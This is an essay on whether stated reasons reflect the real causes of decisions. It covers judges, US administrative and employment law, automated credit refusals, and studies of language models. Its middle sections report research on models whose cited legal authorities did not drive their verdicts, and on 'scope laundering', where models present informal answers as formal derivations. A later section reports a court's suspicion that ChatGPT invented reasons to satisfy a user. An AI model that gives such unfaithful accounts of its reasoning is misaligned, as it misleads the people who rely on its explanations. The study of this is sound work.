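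Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the experimenters could see the effect of the words by comparing groups, but each student belonged to only one group and could not. Tide may also have come to mind because a student's mother used it, with the words making it more likely. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse. If so, position affected their choice only through the order of comparison, and they weren't simply wrong to deny that it mattered. But a difference in quality still can't explain a choice between identical stockings.

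In a 2005 paper in *Science*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the face they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, or at most 26 percent if we include those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Their explanations for the swapped faces were about as detailed and confident as those for faces they had chosen. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

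The researchers call this *choice blindness*. The man's explanation can't describe what caused his choice, because he chose the other photograph. But the experiment is weaker evidence about explanations given in trials without a swap. Someone who has forgotten a face and trusts the experimenter will naturally look at the photograph and say what is attractive about it. The same person might give an accurate reason for a choice they remember. The stakes were also trivial, and a judge who has worked on a case for months is unlikely to forget who won.

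### Experiments on judges

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich have tested thousands of judges, usually at judicial conferences. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), they gave 167 federal magistrate judges a description of a serious injury and asked how much they would award. Half of the judges first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case because the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The injuries were so severe that the claim was clearly worth more than that, and almost every judge denied the request. The judges who had ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, while the others awarded an average of $1,249,000.

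A judge could defend either figure by listing medical bills, lost earnings and pain. Such a list would not show the influence of the $75,000, and the judge could not notice that influence because he or she had seen only one version of the case.

*Heart Versus Head* (2015) tested whether sympathy for a defendant affects how judges rule. A man had pasted a forged visa into his genuine passport, and the judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification card under the statute. Some judges read that he had entered the country to earn money for his sick daughter, and others read that he had come to find someone for a drug cartel. His motive had no bearing on the meaning of the statute, but about 44 percent of the judges who read about the daughter ruled against him, compared with about 60 percent of those who read about the cartel.

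The usual objection is that these judges spent a few minutes on a written summary, with no lawyers arguing the case and no opinion to write. The experiments therefore removed the check that judges say they rely on. The results also varied. In a 2005 study, judges mostly failed to disregard evidence that the law told them to ignore, such as a privileged conversation, but they did disregard a confession that the police had obtained by violating the right to a lawyer.

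In a 2016 study, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes with the papers from an appeal at an international war crimes tribunal, and asked them for a decision with written reasons. Some judges had a precedent that favoured the defendant, and others had one against him. The researchers also varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions, but how sympathetic the defendant was had a large effect. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

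This study comes closest to showing a gap between judges' opinions and the causes of their decisions. But 32 judges is a small sample, the precedent was weak, and few American judges know the law of war crimes. They may rely less on sympathy in areas of law they have practised for decades. Comparing groups also doesn't show which judges would have ruled differently for a different defendant.

### Swapping the authority

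With a language model, researchers can run the same case twice and change only the law. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, did this with seven open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They told each model to reason step by step and name the legal authority it relied on. The models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 percent of their answers, depending on the model and the type of case. They then replaced the authority and checked whether the answer changed.

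Suppose prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters. The model has to determine whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Then it gets the same facts with Article 8 replaced by Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. The swap took a different form for each collection of cases, and each comparison used about 30 cases per model.

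| Cases | What the researchers replaced | Answers that changed | Answers that changed where the correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights (ECHR) | Article of the Convention | 31.0–65.5% | 21.4–53.3% |
| US Supreme Court (SCOTUS) | Area of law the case is said to concern | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Contract clauses (ContractNLI) | Obligation the contract is said to contain | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
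| Other US decisions (CaseHOLD) | Name of the cited precedent | 0.0–21.7% | not tested |

Using a larger model or one trained for legal reasoning did not consistently make the verdict depend on the authorities cited. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that a citation is a poor guide to whether the verdict depends on the authority. However, some of the unchanged answers are what a good lawyer would give.

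The CaseHOLD figures are the lowest and the least worrying. The model reads an excerpt that cites a precedent, with the statement of what the precedent held removed, and chooses the missing statement from five options. The researchers changed only the precedent's name, to "Doe v. Roe". Lawyers rely on a precedent for what it decided, and the rest of the excerpt may make that clear without the name. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the name may have been redundant rather than ignored.

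In the human rights cases, the swap changes the question as well as the citation. The answer "no violation" can be right under both articles, in which case the verdict should stay the same. The last column of the table therefore includes only cases where exactly one of the two answers should be yes. In those cases, an unchanged verdict must be wrong under one of the articles, so other grounds can't justify it.

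Even there, we shouldn't expect a change every time, because a model that pays close attention to the authority will still make mistakes. If it answers each question correctly with probability a, and its mistakes are independent, its two answers will differ when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of a change = a² + (1 − a)².

Qwen3-8B answered 88.9 percent of the human rights questions correctly, so its verdict should have changed about 80 percent of the time. It changed 48.1 percent of the time, which suggests that the model often didn't respond to the article. On the contracts, its accuracy was 76.7 percent, so its verdict should have changed about 64 percent of the time. It changed for 8 of the 12 contracts, or 66.7 percent, so the contract results don't suggest that this model neglected the authority, beyond making ordinary mistakes.

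Some of the verdict changes after a swap probably had nothing to do with the law, because merely rewording the question about the same article changed the verdict in 13.8 to 23.3 percent of the human rights cases. The researchers also counted an authority as named if its name appeared in the text, so the figures of 66.7 to 100 percent don't measure how often the models applied it properly.

Developers can train a model to write better legal rationales without checking whether those rationales record how it decided the case. In *JPO*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward models for reaching the right charge and sentence in Chinese criminal cases, for including every stage of the reasoning, and for making the stages fit together. Legal experts' ratings agreed fairly well with these automatic scores. But a model that chose the sentence first and then found a charge and statute to fit, as Hutcheson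 might have done, could earn the same reward.

### Contract clauses in logic

For some legal questions, a computer can check whether the stated grounds support the answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) applies a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, to confidentiality agreements. A clause P *entails* a claim H if P and not-H can't both be true, and *contradicts* it if P and H can't both be true. Otherwise, the clause is *neutral*.

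Lawyers often judge entailment less strictly. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use confidential information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Many lawyers would say that the recipient therefore may not use it for any purpose the agreement doesn't state, but that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When the researchers relabelled 400 examples from an existing collection by the strict standard, 71 changed from entailment to neutral.

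Five language models translated clauses and claims into logic. A solver then worked out the answer from each translation, and the same model also gave its own answer, supposedly by working through the same formulas. All five models were more accurate than the solver. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0 percent against the solver's 74.5 percent, and Qwen2.5 scored 69.1 percent against 48.3 percent. Part of the difference arose because errors in some translations stopped the solver from running.

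But the models' answers often didn't follow from the formulas. A model would report that a clause entailed or contradicted a claim, as if it had derived this formally, when the solver found that the same formulas did neither. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*. Its rate ranged from 15.3 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5 percent for Qwen. Excluding invalid translations lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6 percent. The researchers infer that the models reasoned informally and presented the result as formal, but a model might instead have tried to work through the formulas and made a mistake.

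The answer may still be right even if the stated derivation is invalid. Suppose the translation left out an assumption that the contract contains. A model that went back to the English could still answer correctly, but the solver could not, because it uses only the formulas.

Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn a neutral result into an entailment or a contradiction. A lawyer would then decide whether to accept them. For the disclosure clause, the lawyer would only need to check whether the agreement states a purpose. If it does, the lawyer has a valid argument for the answer, even if the model never considered the point.

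## When does the law demand the reason actually relied on?

Lawyers often find a good argument for a decision after someone else has made it. Whether a court can uphold the decision on that argument depends on who made the decision and what the court has to check. An American appeals court may affirm a trial judge's ruling for a reason the judge never considered, but it usually can't uphold a government agency's decision that way. An employer who dismisses someone for an illegal reason can't escape liability by finding a legal one later.

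### Where a good reason is enough

Suppose a trial judge dismisses a lawsuit because the plaintiff filed it too late. On appeal, three judges conclude that the plaintiff filed in time but had no legal claim. They can still affirm the dismissal, because they answer questions of law for themselves and the plaintiff would lose again if they sent the case back.

Courts are just as lenient with most statutes. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal laws on grounds other than those Congress stated. Unless a law restricts a fundamental right or classifies people by something like race or sex, courts uphold it if any legitimate purpose could rationally support it. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a case about cable television, the Court said it was entirely irrelevant whether the purpose that judges could think of had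 actually motivated Congress. Hundreds of legislators vote for a bill, often for different reasons, and the Constitution doesn't require them to state those reasons. The Court is stricter when a law treats men and women differently. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), which ended the exclusion of women from a state military college, it required a genuine justification rather than one invented for the lawsuit.

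Juries give no reasons, and courts avoid asking for them. Thorlin (2021), in *Can Agencies Lie?*, cites a 1987 case in which the Supreme Court let a verdict stand despite reports that jurors had used alcohol, marijuana and cocaine during the trial.

The Court took a similar approach to police stops in *Whren v. United States* (1996). Plain-clothes drug officers in Washington saw a truck wait at a stop sign for an unusually long time, turn without signalling and speed off. They pulled it over and saw bags of crack cocaine in a passenger's hands. The defendants argued that the officers had used the traffic violations as an excuse to look for drugs. The Court unanimously held that the stop was lawful whatever the officers' motive, because they had good grounds to believe that the driver had broken traffic law.

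The defendants had a point, though, because traffic rules are so detailed that almost every driver breaks one before long. An officer who wants to stop a particular car only has to follow it until that happens, so a valid ground for the stop is weak evidence of why the officer made it. The Court answered that drivers who think the police chose them because of their race should rely on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, where the officer's actual motive does matter.

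### Holding an agency to its grounds

Courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency relied on, a rule that comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, relying on court decisions about the duties of people who manage other people's money. The Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't support the refusal. The SEC's lawyers offered a better reason, drawn from the agency's experience with reorganisations, but the Court wouldn't consider it because the SEC hadn't based its refusal on it.

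The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, this time making the judgement itself, based on its own experience and the purposes of the statute. In 1947 the Court upheld the new order, so the managers still lost.

The 1943 opinion compared the SEC to a jury. If a case turns on a fact that only a jury may decide, an appeals court can't supply the missing verdict, however clear the evidence seems. Similarly, Congress had let the SEC choose among several lawful outcomes, and a good argument for one of them doesn't show that the SEC would have chosen it.

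A recent case shows how strictly courts can apply the rule. A doctor asked the Department of Health and Human Services to reconsider a report about him in a national database, and the department replied that he wasn't eligible for further review. After he sued, the department said it had examined his new evidence and rejected his request on the merits. In *Doe v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, Oldham (2026), writing for a federal appeals court, found that the department's own guidance made the doctor eligible. The court refused to credit the new explanation, whether or not it was true, because the department had never given it to the doctor.

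### Late reasons and false ones

The *Chenery* rule excludes reasons that come too late, but not *pretexts*, which are false reasons given on time. The Supreme Court recently addressed both problems in 5–4 decisions written by Chief Justice John Roberts.

*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned reasons given after a decision. In 2017 the acting head of Homeland Security ended DACA, a programme that gave many people who had arrived in the country as children protection from deportation, saying it was unlawful. After a court found this explanation inadequate, her successor issued a memo that defended the decision partly on policy grounds. The Supreme Court held that the department could either elaborate on its original reasons or make a new decision, but couldn't defend the old decision with new reasons. Judged by the original explanation,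 ending DACA was arbitrary because the department hadn't considered keeping the protection from deportation while removing the benefits that came with it, or how much people had come to rely on the programme.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the rule exists to stop lawyers from making up reasons in court, but this memo came from the cabinet secretary. He saw little sense in ignoring her explanation and then sending the case back so the same department could explain itself again.

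*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned the reason Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross gave for adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Chief Justice John Roberts found that the evidence before Ross reasonably supported adding the question. But internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that the Justice Department had requested it only after his staff looked for a department that would. Roberts concluded that the voting rights explanation was contrived, and the Court sent the decision back to the Commerce Department.

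On Roberts's reading of the evidence, this case resembles the carried 1 because Ross gave an adequate reason on time, but that reason hadn't produced the decision. (The four justices who joined Roberts on pretext also thought the decision was arbitrary on other grounds.) Roberts made clear that an agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated ones, and that political motives don't invalidate a decision by themselves. He objected because Ross's *only* stated reason seemed to have played no real part in the decision.

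Before this case, according to Thorlin, the law tacitly allowed agencies to lie about their reasons. In 1985, for instance, a court upheld a rule on an alternative rationale while remarking that its author seemingly "had not the slightest idea what he was talking about".

### Why agencies?

Stack traces the *Chenery* rule to limits on how Congress may delegate its power. On this account, a delegation is constitutional only if the agency must state its grounds for using the power. Officials who answer to the public, not just the agency's lawyers, must then commit to those grounds. This would also explain why courts don't apply the rule to Congress, which is using its own power.

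Eidelson, who helped represent some of the challengers in *Regents*, explains the two Roberts opinions differently in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, where the pair are thought to force an administration to face the political consequences of its choices. If officials say that the law compels them to end DACA, voters who like the programme may blame the law. If officials give their policy reasons only in the middle of a lawsuit, the public can't respond in time. If they give a false reason, people debate the wrong thing.

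Eidelson's explanation better shows why the stated reason should be the real one, since an agency that publishes a pretext has still stated its grounds. But officials who want to avoid embarrassment may keep their real reasons out of their emails, leaving a court nothing to compare the stated reason with. It is also unclear what an agency should do after a court rejects a pretext. Thorlin asks whether it may reissue the same decision with a better paper trail, must find a different explanation, or must give up. Thorlin proposes that courts review a reissued decision more strictly, because the agency has lost the benefit of the doubt.

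The dissenters in the census case thought looking for pretexts would do more harm than good. Justice Clarence Thomas warned that opponents of a policy could use lawsuits to harass officials with demands for testimony and documents. An agency's decision also involves many people, who may have different reasons for it.

Some critics want to relax the *Chenery* rule. *Chenery Unmasked* argues that relying on a later reason is sometimes sensible, and that courts have evaded the rule because it is too rigid. Since judges created the rule, they can replace it with a more flexible one. This argument is most persuasive when the agency would obviously reach the same result again, as the SEC did in 1947. But a lawyer defending a decision can try many arguments and present only the best, like the speaker with 50 private attempts. Judges who give agencies leeway on policy are likely to accept some weak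 arguments.

The critics gained a new argument in 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that a statute has a single best meaning, which courts must find for themselves. For the previous forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. Now that an agency has no choice about what a statute means, on such questions it is less like a jury and more like the trial judge whose dismissal an appeals court can uphold for a reason the judge didn't give.

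The federal appeals court in Washington raised this possibility in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Companies need a permit for changes that significantly increase pollution from a large plant. A 2020 rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets them subtract a project's reductions from its increases at the first stage of deciding whether they need one. At that stage, a project that adds 60 tons of a pollutant a year and removes 50 now counts as adding 10 tons instead of 60. Environmental groups argued that the EPA had relied on its old freedom to interpret ambiguous statutes, and that the court therefore couldn't uphold the rule as the best reading of the Clean Air Act.

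Judge Karen Henderson wrote that there is "reason to think" *Chenery* no longer applies to pure questions of statutory interpretation, but left the matter open. *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026), a commentary from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation by its lawyer Michael Pepson, reports that a judge in a consumer finance case had already reached that conclusion.

Henderson didn't need to decide the question because the EPA had also said in 2020 that its rule matched the best reading of the Act. If an agency gives several grounds and would clearly have acted on one of them alone, a court can uphold its action on that ground. The court was confident that the EPA would have issued the rule on that ground alone.

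### The same decision anyway

Courts ask a similar question when the law forbids a particular reason. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), an Ohio school board declined to renew a teacher's contract. It complained that he had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress and had made obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court treated the first as protected speech and held that the teacher first had to show that it was a motivating factor. The board could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Without that defence, a teacher who expected to lose his job could protect himself by criticising the school just before the board met.

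Under this test, a forbidden reason can contribute to a decision without making it unlawful if the lawful reasons would have been enough. In 1991, Congress adopted a different rule for job discrimination based on race, sex, religion or national origin. An employee who proves that one of these was a motivating factor has proved a violation. An employer who would have made the same decision anyway avoids damages and doesn't have to reinstate the employee, but a court can still declare that the employer broke the law and award legal fees.

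In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995), a newspaper discovered its lawful reason too late for it to have played any part in the dismissal. The newspaper had dismissed Christine McKennon, who was 62, and she sued for age discrimination. During the lawsuit, she admitted that she had copied confidential documents while working there, and the newspaper said it would have dismissed her for that alone. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this couldn't excuse discrimination, since an employer can't act on something it doesn't know.

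The discovery did limit what McKennon could recover. If the newspaper proved that it would have dismissed her for the copying, she would normally not get her job back, and she would recover lost pay only up to the day it found out. For example, an employee on $3,000 a month whose employer learned of such misconduct ten months after dismissing her would recover about $30,000. The employer is liable because of its actual reason, but the valid reason it found later reduces what it owes.

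### Explaining an automated refusal

People turned down by an automated system may not know which decision to contest, let alone which reason. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated the customer's credit as insufficient. EU data protection law entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

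*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its ruling, says a firm that automates credit assessments must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which personal data the firm used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm isn't concise or intelligible. A firm that considers the information a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

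This appears to exclude a rule that merely imitates the system's scores, like the one that based the loan applicant Ann's score on her income when the network used only her savings. The Court also suggested telling people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different, which would have exposed the mistake in Ann's case.

American lenders have an older duty with a similar aim. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's statement of reasons for refusing credit to be specific and to give the principal reasons. The official commentary adds that these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of an applicant's car counted against them, the lender has to say so and can't substitute a more plausible reason, even if the applicant can't see what the car's age has to do with repaying a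 loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted, so the applicant may learn less about the method than a customer in the EU would.

### Whose reasons are ChatGPT's?

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants to scholars and organisations, worth over $100 million. Federal judge McMahon (2026) found in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had made the final decisions.

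One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He told it to begin with yes or no and explain briefly, but he never defined DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibit and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Fox put the answers into the lists of grants to cancel, under the heading "DEI Rationale".

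The cancellation letters didn't mention DEI or ChatGPT. One version said that the grant no longer met the agency's needs and priorities, and that the agency was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. The government first gave the court only 27 documents, none of which showed how it had chosen the grants. After McMahon ordered it to produce the rest, it handed over about 3,700 more. McMahon explained that these were needed because the census case requires justifications to be genuine.

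The government argued that any discrimination in the classifications came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers wholesale. The government couldn't name any grant that Fox had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT. In her ruling, McMahon called the classifications "the Government's own" (quoted in Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*). She held that the government had punished people for their viewpoints, had used characteristics such as race, religion and sex to select grants, and had let DOGE act without legal authority.

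The ruling didn't depend on what led ChatGPT to say yes. ChatGPT wrote each explanation after its answer, as Fox had asked, and McMahon suspected that it had supplied reasons simply to satisfy Fox. But the court needed to know what the officials had acted on, which was ChatGPT's output. Ascher points out that such open evidence of a discriminatory motive is extremely rare.

It is less clear that the DEI label decided the fate of each grant. By the ruling's figures, the government cancelled 1,057 of the roughly 1,477 grants on its lists because of their supposed connection to DEI, and spared only about 40 grants made under the Biden administration. About 420 grants were therefore cancelled without the label, so a grant without it still had roughly a nine in ten chance of cancellation. But this wouldn't have given the government a same-decision defence, because McMahon found that it had also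 targeted grants for dating from the Biden administration, and held that this reason was unconstitutional too.

A court would have more difficulty if officials handed a policy choice to a model and then published the model's explanation as their own. The officials would have stated their grounds on time, as *Chenery* requires, but perhaps nobody in the agency would know what had produced the choice. Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, doubt that an agency can show its work then. They want courts to be stricter when an agency uses AI for value judgements than when it uses AI to find or summarise documents.

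### Advice after a refusal

Even the true reason for a refusal may not help the applicant. Suppose a family applying for public housing in the US has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Under federal rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. The explanation from a language model gives only the high assets as the reason. This is correct, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

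Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, uses this case to introduce a test of whether acting on an explanation could work. Let each reason R₁, R₂ and so on be a smallest set of facts that is enough for the refusal, leaving aside what the person is applying for. Let C be the facts in the explanation that the person could change without applying for something else. Some change to those facts would reverse the decision if and only if

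C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i,

which means that C contains at least one fact from every reason. The family's reasons are {assets} and {home}, so the explanation has to mention both. If all the reasons had a fact in common, mentioning that fact would be enough.

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules, covering public housing, food assistance, student aid and access to computer systems, into programs that give exact decisions. Twenty language models then explained refusals. In six of the seven systems, when a refusal had several reasons, a single correct reason almost never gave the person a way to succeed. Even among explanations that gave at least one reason completely, 37 percent failed the test.

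Checking whether the reasons were correct identified these failures no better than chance. Models that judged correctness rated 84 to 89 percent of explanations highly. But when Arunkumar V asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna whether *acting* on an explanation would get the request approved, it rated a workable explanation above an unworkable one about 97 percent of the time.

The strongest models passed the test for 92 to 99 percent of refusals with several reasons, though their average fell to 84 percent for refusals with four or more reasons. The weaker models did substantially better when asked for every rule behind the refusal. The test is lenient, because an explanation can pass without saying what to change. When three of the smaller models proposed specific changes, making those changes led to approval only 17 to 21 percent of the time. These figures come from simplified rules and invented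 applications, so they don't show how often real applicants get bad advice.

A lender or housing office can therefore give its actual reason and still mislead people about what to do next. The commentary on Regulation B says that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful. That may suit a credit score that adds up many factors, but not a list of conditions that are each enough for a refusal. The EU Court's suggestion would work better for the family seeking housing. If the office had to say how lower assets would have changed the result, it would have to admit that it would still have refused, and the family could ask why.
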